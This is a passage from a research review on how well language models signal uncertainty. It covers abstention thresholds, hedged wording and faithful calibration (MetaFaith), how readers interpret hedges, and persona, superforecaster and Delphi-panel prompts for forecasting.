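Nine open models each answered up to 1,000 questions from each of two sets. The models called the tool more often after a sentence expressing doubt than after one expressing confidence in all 18 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. This difference, which Saxena and Upadhyay call "sensitivity", measures how strongly a model reacts to the sentence and is unrelated to d′.

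To check whether the models changed their decisions on the right questions, the researchers also ran each model without the tool and recorded which questions it answered correctly. A change counted as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed, or switched to answering without the tool on one it had solved. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%.

That figure needs a baseline, which isn't 50%. The models solved most of the questions unaided, so a model that switched to the tool on random questions would usually do so where it didn't need help. The researchers therefore calculated the share to expect if the same number of changes in each direction had fallen on random questions. The difference is the targeting lift:

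targeting lift = well-targeted share − share expected from random changes

The median lift over random changes was only 2 percentage points. On one question set, Gemma4-E4B called the tool on 13% of questions after confidence and on 80% after doubt. Of its 653 changed decisions, 190 (29.1%) were well targeted, slightly below the 29.5% expected from random changes. The largest lift was 18.8 points, for Qwen3-4B on the same set.

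The same sentence appeared on every question, so it contained no information about which ones were hard. A model that obeyed it every time would have a lift of zero. The models could have done better by combining the sentence with their own limited knowledge of which questions were hard. In 17 of the 18 combinations, models without any inserted sentence called the tool more often on questions they had failed than on those they had solved, although the median gap was only 5.6 points. Doubts that a model writes itself may be better informed than inserted ones, but this experiment doesn't test them.

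### When a lower threshold is worth having

An unnecessary search usually does little harm, and the same can be true of an unnecessary "I don't know". If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, declining more often can be worthwhile even when the model is no better at picking which questions to decline.

The HumbleBench rates show how much worse a wrong answer has to be than no answer. In this calculation, a right specific answer gains one point, "None of the above" counts as no answer and gains nothing, and a wrong specific answer loses some amount. On questions with a correct specific option, the models chose it 71.29% of the time with the plain prompt and 64.57% with the cautious one. Combining these rates with the others gives the following outcomes.

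| Per 1,000 questions, rounded | Plain prompt | Cautious instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right specific answer | 609 | 552 |
| Wrong specific answer or unreadable reply | 309 | 299 |
| "None of the above" | 82 | 150 |

With the cautious instruction, the model gives about 57 fewer right answers and about 10 fewer wrong ones. This improves the overall score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly six times the credit for a right one, or about four times if correct rejections receive the same credit.

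The averages again depend heavily on DeepSeek-VL2 and Molmo-D. Without them, the instruction removes 30 right answers and 26 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile once the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.2 times the reward for a right one. For Qwen2.5-VL alone, it removes 26 right answers and 33 wrong ones, which is worthwhile even if the penalty is slightly smaller than the reward. An instruction that helps one model may not help another.

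A model's starting threshold also matters. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on deciding whether to call a tool. They were about equally good at telling cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't, but gemma-2-9b rarely called it, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it far too often. Encouraging tool use would therefore help gemma-2-9b, while discouraging it would help Phi-3.5-mini.

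A comparison with people suggests that a cautious instruction could help some strong models on HumbleBench. On a sample of questions, five people correctly chose "None of the above" 67.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, but they also made more false rejections (7.6% against 3.3%). These rates give a d′ of about 1.9 for both, with a criterion of about 0.5 for the people and 0.9 for Gemini. This suggests that Gemini could tell when "None of the above" was correct about as well as the people could, and differed mainly in having a higher threshold for choosing it. The sample is small, with only eight "None of the above" questions per person, and Tong and colleagues didn't test Gemini with the cautious instruction.

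### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Instead of asking for caution in general, a prompt can state how sure the model should be before it answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests of language models do this. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, provided that

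penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of three points, and 90% to nine.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models follow such a rule, using 12 versions of four small open models and short factual questions. With the threshold stated as 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher threshold also made the models abstain slightly less.

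Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to the threshold when "I abstain" was an option. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in a later study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

The small models abstained selectively. With the "I abstain" line, they answered fewer than one question in ten but got more than 80% of those right, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer every question. But they abstained almost as often at a threshold of 50%, where answering many more questions would have raised their scores.

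Moon got better results at that threshold by having a simple program, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. The model always answered, then judged in a fresh chat whether the answer was correct. Moon used a record of graded answers to convert this judgment into a probability, and the program kept the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. At 50%, this method kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With one point for a right answer, zero for a wrong one and half a point for an abstention, the method scored 0.092 points more per question than always abstaining. The "I abstain" line scored 0.025 more.

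The advantage depended on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon used a record from one trivia set to judge answers on another, which had many obscure facts, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than both the "I abstain" line and not answering at all.

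## Hedged wording: whether it matches the model's uncertainty, and how readers take it

A model that is bad at deciding when to abstain could still help users by answering and hedging the doubtful parts. This works only if it hedges the claims most likely to be wrong and readers respond by checking them.

Models rarely hedge unless someone asks them to. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues described earlier, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. The share of wrong answers with no hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The raters counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges but not weaker ones such as "likely", so the models were a little more cautious than these figures suggest.

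The wording also didn't show when a model was guessing what the user meant. When a question lacked a key detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise picked an interpretation. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail. Users would have learned more from a phrase such as "assuming you mean Geronimo" than from "probably".

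### Faithful calibration

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether prompts can make a model's wording match its intrinsic confidence, which they call faithful calibration. They split each response into separate claims and give each claim two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds, and intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model makes the same claim when asked again. The faithfulness of a response is then

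faithfulness = 1 − average over all claims of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

One of their examples, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961," makes two claims and hedges only the one about the year. Suppose the first claim has a decisiveness of 1.0 and the model repeats it every time, while "possibly" gives the second a decisiveness of 0.5 and the model repeats it 90% of the time. The gaps between decisiveness and repetition rate are 0 and 0.4, so the faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.80.

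Without "possibly", the second gap would be only 0.1 and the faithfulness would rise to 0.95. The hedge makes this response less faithful because it understates the model's confidence in the year. If the model gave 1961 only 40% of the time, the hedged sentence would score 0.95 and the plain one 0.70. A prompt that makes a model hedge everything can therefore move its wording closer to its intrinsic confidence or further from it.

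### Twenty more answers and a judge

Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts the claims and rates their decisiveness. Its instructions include rated examples, such as 0.689 for a sentence with "probably" and 0.129 for one with "little chance". To test its ratings, Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 short answers and compared Gemini's scores with the average strength that people had assigned to the same hedges in a survey. The correlation was 0.67, and it was 0.68 on 800 longer texts that people had rated directly. Gemini's ratings therefore match human ratings reasonably well on average, but they can differ noticeably on a single sentence.

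To estimate intrinsic confidence, the researchers have the model answer the same question 20 more times. Gemini then checks each new reply against the original claim. A reply that supports the claim counts as 1, one that contradicts it as 0, and an unclear one as 0.5. The average of these scores is the intrinsic confidence.

For example, GPT-4o-mini named A. R. Rahman as the producer of the film *Yuva* without hedging. The answer's decisiveness was 1.0, but the other samples named several different people and the intrinsic confidence was only 0.40. When asked who wrote the film *Partner*, the model replied, "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar." That answer was wrong, but its decisiveness of 0.25 was a good match for its intrinsic confidence of 0.10.

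The method can also score an admission of ignorance as confidence. When GPT-4o-mini said that the author of *The New Troy* was uncertain, its further replies were much the same. Because they agreed, the intrinsic confidence was 1.0, while the decisiveness was 0.35. The reply therefore counts as badly matched, although most users would call it honest. Liu and colleagues exclude responses that contain no claim, but not this one, because "the author is uncertain" is itself a claim.

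The faithfulness score for a whole set of questions in the rest of this comparison is cMFG. It sorts the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, averages the faithfulness within each band, and then averages the bands, so that a large number of easy questions can't dominate the result. If there are answers in every band, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its wording is right for the top band but completely wrong for the bottom one.

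The score has a weakness similar to that of ECE. A model that worded every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.25 on average across the bands, and would score 0.75. Readers could not tell from its hedges which claims to doubt. A rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 can therefore come from more hedging overall, even if the hedges are no better placed.

### Twelve ways of asking for doubt

When not asked to express uncertainty, the study's 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions. They mostly answered decisively, whatever their intrinsic confidence. Four short requests to express uncertainty each helped somewhat, by similar amounts.

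Liu and colleagues then took the plainest of these requests, which told the model to hedge if and only if it was uncertain, and added twelve more elaborate strategies to it one at a time. They tested these on five models and three sets of factual questions. The table shows the faithfulness scores for the plain request and six of the strategies.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average |
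|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Shy personality | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Persona | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Recent costly mistake | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Promise of a reward | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
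| Solved examples with reasoning | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The persona prompt is close to asking for an uncertain scientist, but it lets the model choose the character. The model had to define a persona "who would be best suited to express uncertainty or confidence", describe that person's background and way of speaking, and then answer in character. The prompt raised the average score by only 0.02. GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 0.69 on two of the question sets but fell from 0.54 to 0.39 on SelfAware, which includes many unanswerable questions.

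The personality prompt described an assistant with a "shy and bashful personality" and told it to be cautious and humble. It lowered the score for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, raised it for Qwen, and did not change it for the two Llama models. Shyness is a reason to sound unsure about everything, including answers the model gives every time. A related prompt told the model that it had recently made a serious mistake through overconfidence and should match its wording to its confidence. This prompt did slightly better, perhaps because the instruction was to match confidence and not just to be modest.

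Solved examples did best. For each model, the researchers picked questions it had answered consistently and questions it had not, then wrote decisive answers to the first group and hedged answers, with some reasoning about the doubt, to the second. The prompt contained four of these examples, so it used the model's own record to show how wording should match uncertainty, which no role can do.

All of these differences are small, and the comparison favors the added strategies because Liu and colleagues tried five to ten wordings of each and reported the one with the best average on the same models and questions. They did not select the plain request this way at this stage. The persona's gain of 0.02 could disappear with a different wording.

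### Prompts about a self-aware speaker

MetaFaith, the method the paper is named after, uses another language model to write the prompts. The researchers use a "master prompt" to ask GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten system prompts that would make any model express its confidence faithfully. The master prompt also specifies one of three strategies, all based on metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking).

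One strategy asks the model to reflect on its uncertainty before it answers. Another tells the model it has "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning it can accurately sense how sure it is. The last adds a list of phrases and their probabilities to this description, such as 0.87 for "highly likely", 0.51 for "about even" and 0.11 for "highly unlikely". The numbers come from a survey of how people interpret such phrases. Liu and colleagues used this last version for their main results because it did best in early tests.

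The prompts raised the average faithfulness score for all 14 models tested, by 0.07 to 0.24 over the plain request. The advertised gain of "up to 61%" is for Tulu3-70B, which had the lowest starting score and rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Llama-3.3-70B, which started at 0.59, gained about 12%. Accuracy changed by −4 to +8 percentage points, so the prompts did not consistently make the answers more or less accurate.

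More than half of Gemini's average gain comes from one of the ten question sets, HaluEval, where a model judges whether a proposed answer contains a fabrication. Gemini scored 0.00 on HaluEval with the plain request and 0.68 with MetaFaith. A score of zero would mean that Gemini was completely decisive and none of its further replies supported anything it had said. The zero looks more like a problem with how the method handles one-word verdicts than a fact about Gemini. On the other nine sets, Gemini's average rose from 0.59 to 0.65.

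The researchers also tested the phrase list and the description of self-awareness separately, on one set of questions about people, books and films. The table averages the results for the prompts written by GPT-4o and by Claude.

| Model | Plain request | Phrase list only | Self-awareness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
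| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Either part alone produced at least half of the gain. Of the role-like prompts in this study, the self-awareness prompts worked best, much better than the persona or the shy personality. But they also set a task. A typical one calls the model an expert with a precise sense of its own confidence, then states that its task is to communicate this confidence faithfully in every answer. Nobody tested the description and the task separately, so the effect of the role remains unknown. The wording may help mainly because it states the goal more clearly than the plain request did.

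The phrase list and the judge's instructions assign nearly the same values to hedging phrases. "Little chance" is 0.129 in one and 0.1285 in the other, and "we doubt" is 0.224 and 0.2237. The list therefore gives the model the scale the judge uses to score it. A reader who interprets these phrases differently would see a smaller improvement.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from placing hedges better. All 14 averages with MetaFaith lie between 0.63 and 0.69, below the 0.75 that uniform hedging could reach. A correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence would help settle this, but the paper reports only the faithfulness score and accuracy for MetaFaith. It does report correlations for the simpler prompts, and across question sets, 14 of the 16 models showed no significant relation between how decisive they sounded on average and how consistent their answers were.

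Three graduate students in language technology compared MetaFaith with the plain request on 120 questions. For each question they saw three answers from each version, without knowing which was which, and chose the version that conveyed uncertainty more helpfully and reliably. They chose MetaFaith 83% of the time and agreed closely with one another. Seeing three answers let them notice when a model's answers disagreed and check whether its wording reflected this. An ordinary user sees only one answer, so can't make that check.

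### Faithful and wrong

A model can get a perfect faithfulness score even if all its answers are false. If GPT-4o-mini had named A. R. Rahman as the producer of *Yuva* in all 20 further samples, its unhedged answer would have scored 1.0 despite being wrong. Common misconceptions are likely to produce such consistent errors, since the same false claim may appear in many places in a model's training data.

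Liu and colleagues correlated faithfulness with the ECE and Brier score of the intrinsic confidence in 16 models, which gave 32 correlations. Twenty-nine were positive. Lower ECE and Brier scores are better, so wording tended to match intrinsic confidence slightly better in cases where intrinsic confidence was a worse guide to the truth. Half of the correlations were weaker than 0.25, and the strongest, 0.66, came from a version of Tulu3.

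A procedure designed to make a model's confidence more accurate can also make its wording match its uncertainty less well. Fact-and-Reflection has a model collect relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. Its developers reported that this improved calibration, measured against whether the answers were correct. When Liu and colleagues added it to the plain request on four models, faithfulness scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

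A model's words also don't necessarily match the confidence it states as a number. In a further test on four models, the researchers measured confidence by the percentage each model stated when asked, instead of by agreement among its samples. With the plain request for hedging, faithfulness scores were between 0.15 and 0.36, compared with 0.52 to 0.59 when they used the samples. The illustrative prompt asks for both expressions of doubt and probabilities, so a user may get a tentative sentence with a high percentage, or a confident sentence with a low one. A model could avoid this by choosing words to fit a number it has already given, but the experiment didn't test this.

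### How native speakers read a hedge

The faithfulness score gives each hedge a single strength, but readers don't agree on one. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Up to ten native speakers of each language read 80 of these answers and gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to attach to each. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language.

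Speakers of different languages also read the phrases differently. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the most doubtful expressions than English, French or German speakers did. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most confident ones. Because GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, its word choices may explain some of these differences. Still, an Italian speaker might find a cautious answer fairly reliable when an English speaker would check it.

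Terranova and colleagues then used these readings to compare four signals of confidence. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language to 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The probability of the chosen answer letter was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples. Hedged wording, converted into the probabilities readers would infer, came third. Stated percentages were the worst, and the models again favored multiples of five.

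The order of the last two suggests that a prompt asking these models for a hedge gives readers a better idea of how often the models are right than one asking for a percentage, though neither worked well. Some hedged answers implied a probability below 25%, which is lower than the chance of guessing correctly among four options. The researchers also tested a few mid-sized models on questions without answer options. There, hedges had an ECE of 0.49, slightly better than the 0.54 for the average probability of the words in the answer.

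Asking for a hedged answer may also worsen the calibration of the model's answer-letter probabilities. Their average ECE was 0.11 with a plain prompt, but 0.28 when the prompt asked for a hedged answer and included five examples. This is a reason for caution about any prompt that tells a model to both reason and speak doubtfully. Calibration was best in English, significantly better than in every other language except French, so results from English prompts may overstate calibration in other languages. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones were better calibrated in this study.

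### Hedges on wrong and right answers

A well-placed hedge can still fail if readers ignore it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured how people respond to hedges, using recordings of a person and an AI solving a puzzle together. The person could see the target pattern and gave instructions such as "the pink piece". The AI, GPT-4.1, chose from 24 similar pieces that the person couldn't see. In the recordings used for the experiment, it chose the right piece only 36% of the time.

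The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who took the role of the person giving instructions. After each message from the AI, participants said how likely the AI was to have chosen correctly, how confident it sounded, and whether they would accept the move or intervene. The AI's choices were the same for everyone, but different groups saw different messages.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
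|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message plus a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With the original messages, participants accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The AI often just repeated the instruction, which gave participants nothing to check. A precise description of the chosen piece helped a great deal because participants could compare it with what they had asked for, even though the AI sounded just as confident. This suggests that a model can sometimes help its users more by stating exactly what it has done or assumed than by expressing doubt.

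For the third group, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on no right ones. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% among people who saw the same descriptions without hedges. Acceptance of right moves hardly changed. Overall, these participants did about as well as those who could see the board. But no real system could place hedges this way, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

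For the fourth group, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 in a separate request for a probability for each of the 24 pieces, and added a hedge when these probabilities were widely spread. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, barely more than the 64% among all moves. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the hedged right moves and from 57% to 41% on the hedged wrong ones, though the second drop could be chance.

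The fall from 87% to 49% needs some care, since it comes from only 13 moves and the researchers report no separate significance test for it. The overall comparison is firmer. If 36% of moves are right, the acceptance rates imply that participants decided correctly about 56% of the time with descriptions alone, 54% with the model's own hedges added, and 67% with perfectly placed hedges. On balance, the model's hedges did no clear harm to participants' decisions but did not improve them. Participants took the hedges seriously, so they rejected some good moves when hedges were misplaced.

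Unhedged mistakes may also become more convincing when other statements are hedged. Readers accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model's own hedges didn't cover, compared with 56% when there were no hedges at all. The difference is small and may mean nothing, but it fits the idea that readers who see some hedges are reassured by unhedged statements.

The placement was poor because the models' uncertainty rose with some causes of error but not others. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all spread their probabilities over more pieces. When they added pieces that looked like the target, errors rose from 19% to 50% but the spread hardly changed. The models often switched to a look-alike and were almost as sure of it as they had been of the right piece. A model playing a cautious scientist would have to overcome this to place its hedges well, and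 nothing in the experiment suggests that a change of tone would be enough.

People made these choices about recorded moves rather than in a live collaboration, and solving a puzzle with no view of the board is an unusual task. Hedges may help more in other settings. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that first-person expressions of doubt made people less confident in an AI and less likely to agree with it, but made their own answers more accurate.

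### Ratings of a rigorous, honest assistant

Users may also dislike a model that behaves like a careful scientist. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini a system prompt that began "You are a rigorous, honest assistant." Among other things, it told the model to separate what it knew from what it was unsure of, to use phrases such as "I am not certain, but..." and to prefer "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer. Two other prompts told the model to agree with users and affirm them, one mildly and one strongly. A baseline had no added prompt.

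In the first of two experiments, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They then rated the conversation on five-point scales. The rigorous assistant averaged 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. Adjusted for differences between participants, these ratings were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.52 points lower than the baseline's. The ratings of the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly from the baseline's.

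The lower ratings did not reflect less accurate answers. On ordinary exam questions, the rigorous assistant got 53.0% right and the baseline 54.3%. On TruthfulQA, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer, the rigorous assistant finished with 81.9% right and the baseline with 59.6%. This large gain shows that the model could follow its prompt, which explicitly told it not to give way when a user merely repeated a claim. It doesn't show that admitting uncertainty made the answers more accurate.

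The ratings can't show whether people dislike hedges, because the prompt also told the model to contradict users directly, point out gaps in their reasoning and skip unnecessary praise. Any of these could make a conversation feel less respectful, especially on policy questions where neither side is simply right. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't separate disagreement from tone. The mildly agreeable prompt told the model to keep expressions of doubt to a minimum, and users rated that version no higher than the baseline, which is slight evidence against blaming the hedges.

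In the second experiment, 198 other people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the rigorous assistant added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the other groups. The final emails were about equally good across all four groups.

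## Scientist and forecaster roles on questions without a known answer

In most of the experiments so far, someone already knew the right answer, and the model's confidence was its estimate of whether its own answer was correct. Scientists often face questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. A prompt to weigh several possibilities suits these questions best, because the most useful answer is a probability, and changing the model's confidence changes that answer.

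The effect of a role is harder to judge when the answer isn't known. If a cautious role lowers an estimate from 40% to 30%, the new figure may be better or worse, and a single outcome won't show which. Researchers can wait for the outcomes of many forecasts, or hide the results of finished experiments from the model. For risks that nobody can observe directly, they can only compare the model's estimates with those of human experts, who may be wrong too.

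In a small, informal test, a user asked GPT-4o how likely it was that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, would be solved before 2040. The prompt gave the audience as either a researcher or a policy-maker, and half of the versions added that the model was trying to reassure that person. The user ran each of the four versions eight times, in separate conversations. Mentioning reassurance raised the probability by almost 30% for both audiences, while the audience made little difference. Eight runs per version, with one question and one model, are too few to measure the effect precisely, and telling the model to reassure someone is close to telling it to give a higher number. The test also varied the audience rather than the model's role. But the evidence was the same in all four versions, so the change came from the wording alone.

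### Panels of simulated experts

Risk analysts often use the Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s, for quantities that they can't measure. Experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's arguments, and then revise. Three rounds typically take three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz gave every part in this process to a language model. To reproduce earlier studies with human experts, they used panels of five and two rounds:

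1. In the first round, each panelist receives a role, the question and the same evidence, and gives an estimate with reasons, without seeing the other replies.
2. A mediator, also a language model, summarizes the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. It doesn't attribute views to particular panelists or recommend a figure.
3. In the second round, each panelist reads the summary and either revises or confirms the estimate.
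4. The final estimates are combined, usually by taking their mean or median.

For questions about cyberattacks, the five roles were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each had a professional background and a style of reasoning. The compliance officer, for instance, focused on how well security controls work.

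Lorenz and Fritz then replaced these specialists with five superforecasters, a term that usually refers to people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Their descriptions stressed calibrated reasoning over knowledge of security. This is one of the closest published comparisons to the illustrative prompt, since it swaps expertise for careful handling of probability. For each of five levels of model capability, the panels estimated an attacker's chance of successfully developing malware with a language model's help, given a 25% chance without it.

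Changing the roles moved the estimates by an average of 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1, and the direction differed between the two models. Two panels of human experts who answered the same questions differed by 16.6 points. A user would therefore get much the same estimates from either set of roles.

That stability is little evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows the true probabilities and both sets of roles could be wrong by the same amount. The comparison with people also makes the change look smaller than it might otherwise, since two human panels contain different people with different knowledge, while every simulated panelist on a panel is the same model. Every panelist had a role, so the test can't show what the model would have estimated without one.

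### Agreement within a panel

In another of the reproduced studies, on ransomware, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of role. In the first round, different roles on the same model gave estimates 2.4 points apart, and the same role on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the panelists had read the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A user who saw five simulated experts agree this closely might take it as a sign of certainty, when they agree mostly because they all run on the same model.

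A panelist can also abandon a correct answer when it moves toward agreement with the others. One question concerned the average ransom that attackers receive, meaning the average among victims who pay. The briefing gave a typical payment of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims pay. Four of the five Opus panelists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. When it learned that its figure was far above the others, it wrote that it "should moderate downward" and cut its estimate to $275,000.

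Deferring to colleagues made the estimate worse here, even though it looked like humility. The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its figure and wrote that the others were probably answering a different question. Lorenz and Fritz solved the problem by rewording the question, after which every panelist's first estimate, on both models, was within 6% of $550,000.

The panels also differed in how often their written rationales expressed doubt. Human experts expressed substantive uncertainty in 66% of their rationales, GPT-5.1 in about 95% and Opus in about 31%. Eleven features of the rationales, including expressed uncertainty, together explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the task explained, so a reader could have inferred little about a panelist's estimate from how doubtful the rationale sounded.

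Lorenz and Fritz did test accuracy on a related task with known answers. The panels predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of security tasks, given the results of other agents. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other agents' average was used as the prediction. Their expected calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 points.

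These good results seem to come from the evidence rather than the roles. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests but kept the roles, the correlation between predicted and actual success fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one test and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. The panelists' ranges were also less reliable than their single estimates, and contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

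### Thirty-eight prompts for forecasting

A more direct test is to compare forecasts with what later happened. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions from *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated test of AI forecasting. One question asked whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. All the questions had outcomes in December 2024, after the four models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 added or changed something.

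The average Brier scores of the four models ranged from 0.208 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.227 for Llama 3.1 405B. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the models had some skill, but not much. The table shows how the prompts most relevant to playing an uncertain scientist changed the score, where a negative change is an improvement. The main analysis allows for differences between questions and models, and the simpler one averages the changes.

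| Addition to the prompt | Average distance from 50% | Brier change, main analysis | Brier change, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 13.4 points | – | – |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | 15.2 points | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | 15.9 points | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| List three kinds of uncertainty first | 14.2 points | −0.005 | −0.010 |
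| "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | 17.1 points | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Update a starting probability step by step (Bayesian reasoning) | 19.9 points | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | 17.5 points | +0.033 | +0.028 |

No prompt significantly improved the score in the main analysis, and only the last two in the table significantly worsened it. In the simpler analysis, after correction for the number of prompts, the two prompts that refer to similar events improved the score, as did one that asked for a general principle to guide the forecast. The evidence that referring to base rates (how often similar events happen) helps is therefore encouraging but weak.

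The superforecaster role went on to describe the model as "known for making well-calibrated predictions", yet it had almost no effect on the score. It did make the forecasts bolder. A simple identity shows why bolder forecasts need not score better:

Brier score = 0.25 + average squared distance from 50% − average distance towards the right outcome

Distances from 50% are given as fractions, and a forecast on the wrong side of 50% counts as a negative distance towards the right outcome. Moving further from 50% always adds a penalty, which a forecaster offsets only by being on the right side often enough. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the superforecaster role moved forecasts about two percentage points towards the right outcome, but the added penalty cancelled roughly two thirds of the benefit. With Bayesian reasoning, forecasts moved much further from 50% but hardly any closer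 to the right outcome. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning.

The warning about overconfidence most resembles the illustrative prompt's instruction about manner, and it did not noticeably change the score or the boldness of the forecasts. The instruction to propose five answers did poorly, so the illustrative prompt's similar request for three possible answers might too. But the five-answer instruction also told the model to select the most promising answer, which may have discarded the uncertainty. The illustrative prompt keeps a probability for every possibility, and none of the 38 prompts did this.

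A second experiment tested longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. One prompt described a superforecaster in much more detail and included an explanation of calibration and the Brier score, an instruction to begin with base rates, and ten principles of good forecasting. It changed the score by only −0.002. Combining the base-rate instruction with step-by-step reasoning had no effect in the main analysis, although each had looked promising alone. The worst result, a 0.023 increase in the score, came from a procedure written by human superforecasters, in which the model worked out the odds of the event if various related statements were true.

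The forecasts probably had limited room for improvement. Some questions were close to coin tosses, such as whether a French airport would be warmer on December 15 than a week earlier, and the models had no news to consult. The models are also two years old. None of the prompts assigned a scientist role, but these results make it unlikely that the role alone would have improved the forecasts much.

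### Predicting the results of biology experiments

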